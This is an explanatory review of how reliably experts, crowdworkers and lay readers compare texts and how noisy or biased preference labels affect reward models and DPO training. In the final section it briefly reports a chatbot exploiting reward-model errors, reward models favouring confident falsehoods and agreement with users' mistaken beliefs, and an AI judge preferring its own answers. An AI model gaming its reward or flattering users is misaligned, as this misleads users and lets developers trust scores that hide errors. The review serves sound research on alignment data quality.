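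Benton and Gallacher were similarly sceptical of a report on the No More Marking blog that judges could compare GCSE English essays in 23 seconds on average. They calculate that comparing essays as long as those in their own study at that speed would require reading almost 3,000 words a minute. They suggest that the GCSE essays may have been much shorter or that the judges had seen them many times before.

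### Research reports written by AI systems

AI "deep research" systems search the web or academic papers and write long reports with citations. The largest of these studies of how consistently people compare such reports is *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). It covers 5,651 pairs of reports, each pair answering the same question. Three people judged each pair, and each had to choose a winner.

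The judges agreed on 71.4% of pairs, a kappa of about 0.43. By the formula given earlier, a single judge would be right at most 83% of the time. All three judges agreed on 57.8% of pairs, so about four in ten of the final preference labels were decided by a two-to-one vote.

Agreement varied by topic, with a kappa of 0.50 for law and regulation, 0.48 for science and technology, 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. If choices split evenly between the two reports, these correspond to agreement rates of about 75%, 74%, 69% and 67%. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to how verifiable the topics are. This is plausible, because judges who disagree about what a law requires can look it up, while those who disagree about a painting may simply have different tastes. But the pairs in some topics may also have been closer in quality.

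Lv and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that were close in quality. They generated several reports for each question, removed those with obvious errors or poor reasoning, and kept only the best two. They wanted difficult pairs because comparing a good report with a bad one teaches an AI model little about fine differences. Agreement would presumably have been higher if they had paired reports at random.

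The researchers probably raised agreement by screening the judges and giving them training and supervision that an ordinary crowd would not have had. All 16 judges had at least a master's degree and had passed a screening interview. They then judged 20 practice pairs and had to match the researchers' choices on at least 80%. The instructions warned them not to favour a report for its length, formatting or number of citations, and told them which criterion to put first when the criteria conflicted. During the project, the researchers tested judges with pairs whose answers they had already decided, and reviewed any batch with a kappa below 0.4.

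Lv and colleagues instructed judges to read both reports in full and then reread them side by side, and encouraged them to spend an average of 10 to 15 minutes per pair. At 300 words a minute, that is enough time to read 3,000 to 4,500 words, or two reports of about 750 to 1,100 words twice each. If the reports were much longer, the judges must have skimmed some of the text. The researchers flagged any pair judged in under three minutes, but three minutes is only enough to read about 900 words.

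At 10 to 15 minutes each, three judgements for each of 5,651 pairs come to between 2,800 and 4,200 hours. At half an hour each, they would have taken nearly 8,500 hours.

Hwang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that closeness matters for long reports. They recalculated the agreement between their experts for smaller groups of the six AI systems:

| Systems compared | Agreement between experts |
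|---|---|
| The best and the worst | 73.1% |
| One good, one middling and one poor | 64.1% |
| The three best | 57.0% |
| The two best | 55.3% |
| All six | 55.0% |

The same experts did the same task in every row, so differences in their expertise or instructions can't explain the pattern. The pattern is also consistent with comparisons being harder when texts are close in quality. But the 600 pairs covered 15 combinations of systems, so the figure for any two systems probably rests on only about 40 pairs. The true gap between the top row and the two best systems could therefore be much smaller than the 18 points observed, or larger.

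These percentages are not directly comparable with the 71.4% that Lv and colleagues found, because Hwang and colleagues allowed ties. Lv and colleagues ruled out ties because, in their pilot studies, judges used them mostly for borderline pairs, which then became the noisiest part of the data. Forcing a choice gives every pair a label, but it also hides which choices were close to a coin toss. (Their judges could report how confident they were, which recovers some of this information.)

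Experts also disagree about other kinds of professional work. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI recruited experienced professionals from 44 occupations to compare work products such as legal briefs and nursing care plans, some made by AI models and some by people. Two graders agreed about 71% of the time. Because graders could also declare a tie, this rate's similarity to the one for research reports may be a coincidence.

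### Non-experts and very long texts

None of these studies compared experts with non-experts on long texts. Hwang et al. and OpenAI used only experts. The judges of the longer essays by learners were mostly experts, and although a third of the judges had never examined second-language writing, the paper gives no separate figures for them. Those figures would be useful, though a linguist without examining experience is still very different from a typical crowdworker.

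The judges in the study by Lv and colleagues are harder to classify. The researchers call them experts, but they were closer to well-educated general readers with training in the task. They needed a master's degree and the ability to read long reports critically, but they didn't need to know the topic. They could hand back a pair that was outside their expertise, but 16 people can hardly have been specialists in everything from law to the arts. Their results suggest that such people can agree moderately well about long reports that are close in quality. It is unknown whether people without the training or the degree could do the same.

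Suppose trained judges pick the better of two reports 83% of the time, and non-experts are half as sensitive to differences in quality, so the reports are half as far apart on the non-experts' Bradley-Terry scale. The non-experts would pick the better report about 69% of the time, and two of them would agree on only about 57% of pairs. More comparisons could make up for this lower sensitivity, but not for a shared habit of skimming, which may be more common among non-experts if they find the material hard to follow.

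The results for short essays don't establish whether crowdworkers can reliably compare texts that are long or close in quality. The crowdworkers who matched the linguists could read a whole pair of TOEFL essays in about two minutes, and many of the pairs were far apart in quality. A pair of 5,000-word reports is about 18 times as long, and AI developers often need comparisons between outputs of similar quality. A useful experiment would be to give the same pairs of long reports to experts and crowdworkers, pay both for the time needed to read them, and include some pairs in which the only serious flaw is well past the introduction.

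## When do lay readers and experts prefer different texts?

Lay readers and experts tend to disagree when it takes training or specialist knowledge to notice what makes one text better. The best evidence comes from literary prose, where trained writers strongly preferred human writing and general readers slightly preferred AI writing.

### Literary excerpts by AI models and trained writers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Ernest Hemingway, Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Nearly all the writers had completed or were taking a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing at a leading American university. For each author, the writers and models received the same 20 sample passages, style description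 and plot outline, and wrote excerpts of up to 450 words.

The researchers paired each of 150 human excerpts with an AI excerpt in the style of the same author. Nineteen general readers and three of the 28 writers judged each pair, and no writer judged their own work. The general readers came from a group of 516 college graduates on Prolific, all born and living in the United States or Britain. Without knowing who or what had written the excerpts, readers chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw a passage by the real author and chose the excerpt closer to its style. They could not declare a tie.

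For writing quality, the trained readers picked the AI excerpt about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. These percentages are converted from odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82, where values below 1 favour human writing and values above 1 favour AI. The odds ratios look more extreme than the percentages because they compare the odds of picking an AI excerpt with the odds of picking a human one. In a forced choice the second is the inverse of the first, so the odds ratio is the square of the odds of picking the AI excerpt.

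One example of what the trained readers disliked is Gemini's imitation of Junot Díaz, which described a beach as "stretching out like a metaphor for the distance between you". All three trained readers thought the human imitation was closer to Díaz, whose narrator is chatty and profane, and one complained of Gemini's "overwrought metaphors".

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed the reasons readers gave. The lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, or said an excerpt moved them. The experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. This follow-up had 131 lay judges but the same 28 writers as the original study, so it isn't an independent replication of the experts' preference.

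The follow-up also reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases, which is higher than the 73% implied by the odds ratio. The 82.7% figure probably comes from counting each pair once, by majority vote. If three readers each independently favour the human excerpt 73% of the time, the majority will favour it about 82% of the time.

### What fine-tuning changed

The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works, cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarise each passage. They trained each copy to write its author's original passages from the summaries, leaving out the passages that the human writers had been imitating. Each copy wrote one new excerpt, which readers compared with three human excerpts in the style of the same author, making 90 pairs.

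| | AI chosen by trained readers | AI chosen by general readers | Kappa, trained readers | Kappa, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, quality | 27% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Prompted models, style | 29% | 51% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned models, quality | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned models, style | 74% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.26 |

With the fine-tuned models, both groups preferred the AI excerpts, and the gap between them on quality shrank from about 30 percentage points to 12. How much lay readers and experts disagree therefore depends heavily on which texts they compare. Someone who had tested only the fine-tuned models might have concluded that lay readers could adequately replace experts.

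Fine-tuning seems to have removed features that the trained readers disliked and the general readers hardly minded. Pangram, an AI-writing detector, flagged 97% of the excerpts from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, the trained readers were least likely to prefer those that Pangram scored as most likely to be AI-written. Clichés accounted for about 16% of this link. Some trained readers may also have recognised AI writing and marked it down for that reason, in which case their preferences would not reflect quality alone.

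Other features of the study may have affected the results. The 28 trained readers had themselves written the human excerpts, and many had studied in the same few programmes, so they may have had similar tastes that other literary experts don't share. The human excerpts were imitations written to order, not the writers' own best work. GPT-4o corrected the fine-tuned excerpts for grammar and awkward phrasing before anyone judged them. The excerpts were also short, so the results are weak evidence of whether either group would prefer an AI-written novel.

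### A clear preference from readers who barely agree

On average, the general readers preferred the prompted models' writing. The 95% interval for how often they picked the AI excerpt runs from about 55% to 59%, above the 50% expected if they were choosing at random. But their kappa was only 0.08, which means that two of them agreed on only about 55% of pairs.

Kappa can't detect a preference that is equally strong in every pair, because the correction for chance removes it. Suppose every reader picks the AI excerpt with probability 0.57, whichever pair they see. Two readers then agree 0.57² + 0.43² = 51% of the time, which is exactly the agreement expected by chance when choices split 57 to 43, so kappa is 0. But the study collected 2,850 such choices from general readers, and a 57% share of that many would almost never occur if readers had chosen by coin toss.

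The trained readers picked the fine-tuned models' excerpts over the human ones 58% of the time, almost the same share as the general readers gave the prompted models. But the trained readers agreed with each other on about 84% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.67. They shared definite views about which AI excerpts were better than the human ones, and the split between better and worse was nearly even. The general readers leaned slightly towards AI but had few shared views about particular pairs. Neither the average preference nor the agreement rate can be worked out from the other.

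Low agreement is a more serious problem for someone who wants to know which text in a particular pair people prefer. Treating kappa as the correlation between two readers' choices, the Spearman-Brown formula extends to any number of readers:

reliability of n readers = n × kappa / (1 + (n − 1) × kappa)

General readers agree so little (kappa 0.08) that one reader's choice barely predicts another's. A panel of nineteen has a reliability of 0.62, a little below the 0.68 of three trained readers, and it takes about eight general readers to match one trained reader. But the two panels reliably measure different preferences, so adding general readers improves the estimate of what general readers like without bringing it closer to what trained readers like.

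### Inattention, varied taste or real ties

Low agreement, such as a rate of 55%, has at least three possible causes. Some readers may not be paying attention, readers may want different things, or the texts may be about equally good. Asking the same person to judge the same pair again, or to judge a pair in which one text is obviously worse, can help distinguish these causes.

| Explanation for 55% agreement | Same choice when the pair is repeated | Right choice on an obvious pair |
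|---|---|---|
| About two thirds of readers always guess, and the rest agree completely | 66% | 66% |
| All readers agree when they concentrate, but guess about two thirds of the time | 55% | 66% |
| Readers have firm but different tastes | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| The texts are close to equally good | 55% | nearly 100% |

Neither repeated judgements nor obvious pairs are enough alone. If a reader changes their answer on a repeated pair, the pair may be close or the reader's attention may vary. The repeats also need to be far enough apart that people don't remember their first answer. Obvious pairs can check attention, but they can't show whether a disagreement over other texts comes from a close pair or a difference in taste. The Prolific participants repeated 68% of their choices between chatbot answers after three days. Firm taste can't fully explain that result, but the study alone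 can't show whether the rest was inattention or close pairs.

The literary study did not have these data, but other evidence suggests that inattention was not the whole explanation. Random guessing pulls an average towards 50%, so it can't have produced the general readers' preference for AI. For style, these readers picked the fine-tuned excerpts 80% of the time, which is possible only if at most 40% of their choices were guesses. If readers were equally attentive in both parts of the study, guessing alone can't explain the low agreement on quality, because about two thirds of the choices would have to be guesses.

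Some inattention is still likely. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded people who used AI to write the explanation that accompanied each choice, and people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. But finishing two 450-word excerpts in 30 seconds would mean reading 1,800 words a minute. Longer recorded times don't guarantee careful reading either. *STORIUM*, a 2020 study of AI-assisted storytelling, recruited judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another crowdwork platform. The platform recorded an average of ten minutes per judgement, more than enough to read the passages, but *STORIUM* describes this figure as misleading.

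General readers agreed hardly any more about which excerpt was closer in style to the real author (a kappa of 0.10) than about quality, while trained readers' kappa for style on the same pairs was 0.58. The researchers expected general readers to agree less because literary tastes vary. That is plausible for quality, but judgments of style ought to depend less on taste. A better explanation for style may be that many pairs were ties to general readers but not to trained ones.

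Experts also differ in taste and sometimes have no preference. In *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, four experts compared AI-written analyses without knowing which came from a structured reasoning procedure and which from a simpler baseline. Two preferred the baseline because it was more concrete and more disciplined about facts. One preferred the structured version for its deeper inferences, and the fourth saw no meaningful difference. An agreement rate would count both the differences in taste and the fourth expert's tie as disagreement.

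### Errors and omissions that lay readers can't see

When general readers and experts disagree about literature, it's debatable whether the general readers are missing something or just have other tastes. They are more likely to be missing something when the text they prefer contains a false statement.

Early work on AI-written stories cast doubt on crowdworkers as judges. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) reviewed 45 papers and found that most left out crucial details about how they had used crowdworkers. According to the survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), this and other work found that telling human from machine writing now required English teachers or trained evaluators. The survey also cites evidence that Mechanical Turk workers judge a text more by its form than by its content.

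Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) studied factual answers in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*. They hired experts in seven fields, including biology, economics and law, to compare pairs of answers to Reddit questions and explain their choices. They analysed 50 of these explanations alongside 50 from crowdworkers who had compared answers from WebGPT, an earlier question-answering system.

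The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and the crowdworkers in 20. Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers were more likely to mention conciseness and specific detail, and the two groups mentioned ease of understanding equally often. One expert rejected an answer that wrongly implied that blood thinners break up clots. Another, comparing two explanations of baldness, noted that both left out genetics. A lay reader might catch the mistake about blood thinners by looking it up, but has little reason to look for a cause that neither answer mentions.

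The comparison has weaknesses, which Xu and colleagues partly acknowledge. The two groups judged different questions and answers, and the experts' explanations were about three times as long, which gave them more room to mention everything. The difference in completeness, 12 against 6, could also be due to chance. But longer explanations can't explain why the crowdworkers cared more about conciseness, and the gap in factual accuracy is too large to be due to chance. The crowdworkers could also consult supporting documents, so they may have paid more attention to accuracy than readers without them would.

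More recent evidence suggests that knowledge of the exact topic matters even among researchers. Hwang and colleagues compared an AI judge's scores for long research reports with experts' preferences. The AI judge matched the experts on 65.0% of 60 pairs for questions close to their field, but on only 57.3% of 75 pairs for questions they had written from their own research. This difference could easily be chance. In a follow-up, the experts reviewed cases where the AI judge had disagreed with them about whether a passage was relevant. They accepted its judgment more often on questions close to their field than on their own questions, where they tended to call the difference a matter of opinion. If researchers defer to an AI judge just outside their specialism, lay readers will probably be even more easily persuaded by a plausible report.

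Lay people can judge some facts. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on misinformation, concludes that crowdworkers can effectively identify and classify recent false claims online, including claims about COVID-19. But those crowdworkers had to say whether a claim was true. Someone choosing the better of two long answers has many claims to check, isn't told which ones are doubtful, and may pick a fluent answer without checking any of them. In the experiment on written arguments, novices did worse than experts at this kind of choice.

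Few studies directly compare lay readers and experts on the same long factual texts. There is fairly strong reason to suspect that lay readers overlook errors and omissions, but there is not enough evidence for a good estimate of how often this changes which text they prefer.

### Confident tone

Features that have little to do with quality can also sway choices. A confident tone is one of the most worrying because it can hide errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave AI models hidden instructions to write assertively or cautiously, and in simple or complex language. One group of Prolific participants rated each text from 1 to 5, and another marked whether it contained various kinds of error. The researchers checked 300 of the texts themselves as a stand-in for expert judgement.

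The crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and missed more of them in assertive texts. They thought cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts written without special instructions, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts were often shorter and so made fewer claims. Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with the quality ratings, although this doesn't show which caused which.

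Carelessness is unlikely to explain these results. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues included some answers written for a different prompt, and the crowdworkers rated these below the genuine answer over 97% of the time. Crowdworkers can therefore pass an attention check and still miss factual errors. They also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, though an answer to the wrong question can be true. Their overall impression of an answer seems to have affected how they judged its details.

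These were ratings of 2023 models, not forced choices, and the researchers who served as experts knew what they were testing. If the same habit affects paired comparisons, a larger panel could be wrong more often than a single reader. Suppose one answer in each pair contains a serious error that lay readers can't see, and that answer is the more confident one in 60% of pairs. If each reader picks the more confident answer 65% of the time, a single reader will choose the wrong answer 53% of the time. A large panel will pick the more confident answer nearly every time, so it will be wrong about 60% of the time.

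A preference for agreeable answers creates a similar problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which agreement with the user's existing beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Lay readers are poorly placed to notice when an answer repeats their own mistaken belief, because it looks correct to them.

### Length and formatting

People have a modest tendency to choose longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an analysis in which an AI model following the principle that longer answers are better matched 57.1% of human choices in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two chatbots, and 57.7% in another dataset, PRISM. The match would be about 57% if one choice in seven depended entirely on length and the rest were unrelated to it.

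Not all of this is bias. The same paper warns that penalising length can remove informative content, and length may be part of quality in some texts, such as the legal documents that lawyers compared.

The WebGPT crowdworkers' interest in conciseness suggests that lay readers don't always favour length either. Some AI judges may favour it more than people do. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a large collection of human preferences between long answers, GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice in 419 cases from a test sample. In 248 of these (59%), people had preferred the more concise answer and GPT-4o the longer one. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured a length bias of 12.9% in human judges and 17.3% in AI judges, though its material was spoken dialogue. These comparisons between people and AI don't show whether expertise affects the preference for length.

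Formatting is harder to separate from quality because it can make a long text easier to use. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a public site where the French government collects votes on chatbot answers. It warns that length, confidence and emojis may all win votes for answers that are no more informative, and that some users may not read both answers carefully. Some public chatbot rankings adjust for the effect of style on votes.

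Experts may respond to formatting too. Hwang and colleagues converted all their research reports to one format so that appearance wouldn't influence the experts. The experts ranked reports from one system, Elicit, lower than the AI judge did. The researchers suspect that the conversion spoiled how these reports were meant to look, so it may have biased the experts against Elicit.

### When the lay reader's preference is what matters

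For some purposes, it is no objection that lay readers disagree with experts. A publisher who wants to know which novel will sell should ask people who buy novels. Chakrabarty and colleagues make a similar argument about copyright law, where the effect of AI writing on the market for authors' books can matter in court. They regard the general readers as more representative of the book-buying public than MFA graduates, so the general readers' preference is the relevant one. (They also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI-written passages, though people who take such a quiz are not a random sample of book buyers.)

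The argument also applies to parts of a factual text. An explanation written for the public has to be clear to the public, and an expert may be a poor judge of that. Reviewers who preferred the baseline in *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* complained that the structured version spelled out assumptions obvious to anyone in the field, but a newcomer might have found the same sentences helpful. Hwang and colleagues recommend matching the judges to the purpose, and suggest that people with expertise only in a related field may be a better guide than specialists to what general users want.

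Lay readers who prefer an answer with a hidden error usually don't want the error. Someone who wants to know how blood thinners work, for example, may have mistaken a wrong explanation for a right one. Their choice is good evidence of which answer seems better to them, but not of which one serves their purpose. However, *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, reports research in which people seemed to prefer getting news from AI tools even though they knew the answers weren't perfect. They may reasonably accept some risk of error for convenience, but that is different from wanting a particular answer they know to be wrong.

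Researchers could distinguish an uninformed preference from a real difference in values by having experts mark the errors and omissions in both texts, showing these notes to lay readers and asking them to choose again. If readers switched, their first choice would have been a mistake by their own standards. If they kept their first choice because the other text was too hard to follow, developers would have good reason to take the preference seriously.

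However, what readers are told about the texts can change which one they prefer. HSE, a Russian university, describes an experiment in which Prolific participants tended to prefer AI-written answers when they didn't know the source, but shifted towards human-written ones once they did. A factual error is clearly relevant to someone who wants accurate information, but the relevance of authorship depends on what the reader wants from the text. It may matter more in a novel than in an explanation of blood clots.

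## How reliable are the preference labels that AI models are trained on?

A single preference label is not very reliable. In published datasets, two people usually choose the same answer in about 60% to 80% of pairs, and developers often collect only one choice per pair. Training can still work because random errors largely cancel out over thousands of pairs, but the model also learns the errors that most judges share.

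### How a label trains a model

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and produces a score. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained one on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They treated the difference between two scores as the log-odds that a person would prefer one summary to the other, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Training minimises this loss, averaged over all pairs:

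loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here r is the score, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns log-odds into a probability. If two answers score 1.5 and 0.5, the model gives the higher-scoring one a 73% chance of winning. The loss is 0.31 if the judge chose that answer and 1.31 if they chose the other. Minimising the loss makes the observed choices as probable as possible, which is also the aim when researchers fit scores to essays.

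In an essay scale, each essay's score depends on its own wins and losses, and an essay that won its only comparison would have an infinite score. A reward model instead calculates every score from the text with the same neural network, so a label on one pair also changes the scores of similar answers. The model can therefore learn from texts that appear in only one comparison and score answers that nobody has judged. Developers then train a chatbot to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for becoming too different from the original chatbot.

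Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on the labels themselves. It uses the same loss, but replaces the difference in scores with

d = β × [log(P_new(A) / P_old(A)) − log(P_new(B) / P_old(B))]

P_new(A) is the probability that the chatbot in training would write answer A, P_old(A) is the same probability for a copy from before training, and β is a constant. Suppose β is 0.5 and the chatbot has become four times as likely to write A and half as likely to write B. Then d is 0.5 × log 8, or 1.04, which corresponds to a 74% preference for A. If the label says that people preferred A, training increases d further. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu point out in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) that plain DPO treats every reported choice as correct.

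### How many people judge each pair

Essay scales usually rest on ten or more comparisons per text, but training data have far fewer. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people judge each of about 40,000 pairs, which is more judges per pair than is usual in the field.

Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked people to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Nine answers produce 36 comparisons, but these all come from one person's ranking, so they are far from independent. When the researchers shuffled these comparisons and treated them as separate examples, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the comparisons from a prompt together.

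### Agreement in published datasets

The table includes two more datasets. In the first, from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), crowdworkers chose between replies while chatting with an AI model. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analyses the second, MultiPref, in which two screened experts and two crowdworkers judged every pair.

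| Source | Judges | Texts | Agreement | Ties and form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Trained contractors | Summaries of Reddit posts | 72% | Indifferent answers excluded |
| Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 screened contractors | Answers to OpenAI customers' prompts | 72.6% | Rankings of four to nine answers |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers, compared with researchers | Chatbot replies | About 63% | Weakest preferences excluded |
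| Wang and colleagues | Screened annotators, many of them specialists | Chatbot replies | Weighted kappa 0.890, after filtering | No tie option; pairs with an average near zero not used in training |
| Lv and colleagues | 16 trained graduates | Long research reports | 71.4% | Ties not allowed |
| Jha | Two experts per pair | Answers from six AI models | 49.9% | Five-point scale |

Agreement rates are similar in other datasets. Student annotators in *RMB* (2024) agreed on 70% of pairs when judging helpfulness and 86% when judging harmlessness. Agreement was 67.0% among the graduates whom *HREF* (2024) recruited on Prolific and close to 80% among the people who judged 300 pairs for *TaP* (2025).

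These rates depend on the pairs as well as on the judges. Stiennon and colleagues found about 65% agreement with researchers when the least proficient contractors judged the hardest pairs, and about 85% when the most proficient judged the easiest. Careful selection doesn't guarantee higher agreement either. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group without giving them the screening test, and its members agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more than the screened group. (The test was partly meant to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, which needn't make them agree.)

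The lowest figure, for MultiPref, is hard to compare with the rest because its experts used a five-point scale. On that scale, two experts can disagree without picking opposite winners, for instance when one has a slight preference and the other sees a tie.

The kappa of 0.890, which looks far better than anything else in the table, comes from a filtered dataset, so it doesn't estimate how well two new judges would agree. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgments of each pair that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. If five people chose between A and B by tossing coins, at least three would always make the same choice, so keeping the three choices that agreed most would produce perfect agreement. The effect was smaller in this dataset because the judges used a six-point scale and some pairs had only three judgments.

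It is also a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. If one judge answers "A is slightly better" and another answers "B is slightly better", they are two points apart, and the penalty is a ninth of what it would be if each had called their choice "much better". Both cases are complete disagreements for a reward model that uses only the winner.

In *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset from the same series, people rated answers one at a time. The weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the researchers added annotators, kept the three most similar ratings and had other people review the results. Some of that increase may reflect better ratings, but some must come from discarding the ratings that differed most.

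### Human labels beside AI judges and checkable answers

Human labels are now one of several sources of training data. For mathematics, logic and competitive programming, developers can often check answers automatically and reward the model for correct ones. As Wang and colleagues note, no one can automatically check whether a story is engaging, so tasks like story writing still need some judgment of quality.

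AI judges supply many preference labels. GPT-4 labelled two widely used public datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar. Labelling this way is cheap, but a model trained on the labels inherits GPT-4's mistakes, including its tendency to prefer its own answers.

Developers also combine human and AI labels. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a method that directs human annotators to the examples hardest for AI to label. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), labels from AI judges matched human-verified labels much more often when people guided the process than when the AI judges worked alone.

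Lv and colleagues use human labels less directly. They trained a model to write a scoring rubric for each research question, rewarding it when the rubric gave a higher score to the report that people had preferred. An AI judge then scored new reports against these rubrics, and the scores served as rewards for training a research system. The resulting system scored 49.3 on a benchmark of research reports, compared with 43.4 when the researchers used rubrics written by GPT-5. Human choices therefore seem to have added something useful, even though the judges disagreed on almost three pairs in ten. (AI judges also scored the benchmark, so this isn't direct evidence that people would prefer the reports.)

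These examples come from open research, so they don't show how much the largest commercial models depend on each source. In May 2025, Wang and colleagues observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data. This suggests that expert labels had kept their value, but it doesn't show that non-expert labels had.

### Random error

Suppose that 90% of people would prefer answer A to answer B, but that misclicks and lapses of attention flip 20% of the labels at random. The share of labels favouring A is then 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74. The score gap, which is the logarithm of the odds, shrinks from log(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20 to log(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05. A still has the higher score, as it would with any flip rate below 50%.

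| True preference for A | Share of labels for A | True score gap | Observed score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

The order stays the same in every row, but strong preferences shrink more than weak ones. With 20% of labels flipped, the observed share cannot exceed 80%, so a 99% preference looks only a little stronger than a 90% one. A reward model trained on these labels may therefore underestimate how much people dislike the worst answers.

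Random error also makes labels less informative. If a share e of the labels is flipped, the number of labels needed to detect a slight preference grows by a factor of about 1 / (1 − 2e)². This factor is 2.8 when 20% are flipped, 6 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. A developer with plenty of data can make up for a 20% error rate, but probably not a 45% one.

With one label per pair, nobody can reliably tell which labels have been flipped. If people prefer A 90% of the time and 20% of labels are flipped, 26% of labels will favour B. About two thirds of those are errors, and the rest reflect real preferences for B. If people prefer A only 60% of the time, at the same flip rate, about a quarter of the labels for B are errors, so a developer who changed them all to A would mostly be overwriting real preferences.

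Luo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even someone who knew the true score gap d of every pair, and assumed that each label had a 50% chance of being flipped, would have a 1 / (1 + eᵈ) probability of misjudging whether a label was flipped. This is 10% for a gap of 2.20 and 40% for a gap of 0.41. Finding every flipped label in a dataset requires gaps that grow with the logarithm of the dataset's size. For 10,000 pairs, the gaps would need to exceed about 9.2. Real pairs rarely have gaps this large, since the better answer would have to lose less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

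### Shared bias

Collecting more data does not correct a bias that most judges share, such as a preference for confident answers even when they are wrong. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) ran into this problem in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, where they trained a model on contractors' choices between summaries. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the contractors thought the resulting summaries were good, but the researchers thought them fairly poor. Testing the model only with the same contractors would not have revealed the problem. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their own contractors closely and monitored how often the contractors agreed with researchers.

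A reward model can also exaggerate a bias toward length. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them. When the edits also made a summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Their summarization model had learned to write longer summaries, and adjusting for length reduced how often people preferred them to human-written ones by about five percentage points. The adjusted rate was still about 65%, so length was not the main reason for the model's success.

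Bai and colleagues give an example of a more serious error. Their reward model strongly preferred a confident explanation of American presidential elections, with the wrong number of electors, to an answer that admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. They had told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect them to check facts, and found that they often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. (The researchers had written the election example themselves, and it was unlike the model's training data, which may partly explain the mistake.)

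Shared biases are difficult to find by asking judges for their reasons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), only 5.9% of written justifications mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned factors related to flattery. The researchers took this as a sign that their instructions had kept annotators focused on substance. But the experiment with swapped chatbot answers showed that people can justify choices they never made, so a judge could be swayed by style without mentioning it.

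Comparing two halves of the data doesn't reveal bias shared by both halves either. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on each half of their labels, then trained chatbots to score highly on one of them. The two reward models' scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores than the other. The chatbot had begun to exploit errors found in only one half of the data. But if both halves favoured confident falsehoods, both reward models would score them highly, and this bias wouldn't make the scores diverge. The researchers acknowledge that the two models may share failures like this.

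Jha suggests that averaging doesn't protect reward-model training from differences between groups of annotators, such as experts and crowdworkers who sometimes pick opposite winners, because the training depends on individual labels. Jha describes this as a conjecture and didn't test reward models. The claim seems right for systematic differences but too pessimistic for random ones. A reward model effectively averages over thousands of similar pairs, so random differences should largely cancel.

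### Divided opinion

People may also disagree because they want different things. Suppose that 60% of judges always choose A and 40% always choose B. If a different judge labels each such pair, 60% of the labels will favour A. The labels would look the same if every judge found the answers almost equal and chose A 60% of the time. In both cases, the reward model learns a score gap of 0.41.

If everyone is nearly indifferent, it hardly matters which answer a chatbot gives. If opinion is divided, a chatbot trained to maximise its reward will still tend to give A to the 40% of users who firmly prefer B. The majority may also depend on which raters were hired, since a panel with the opposite split would train the chatbot to give everyone B.

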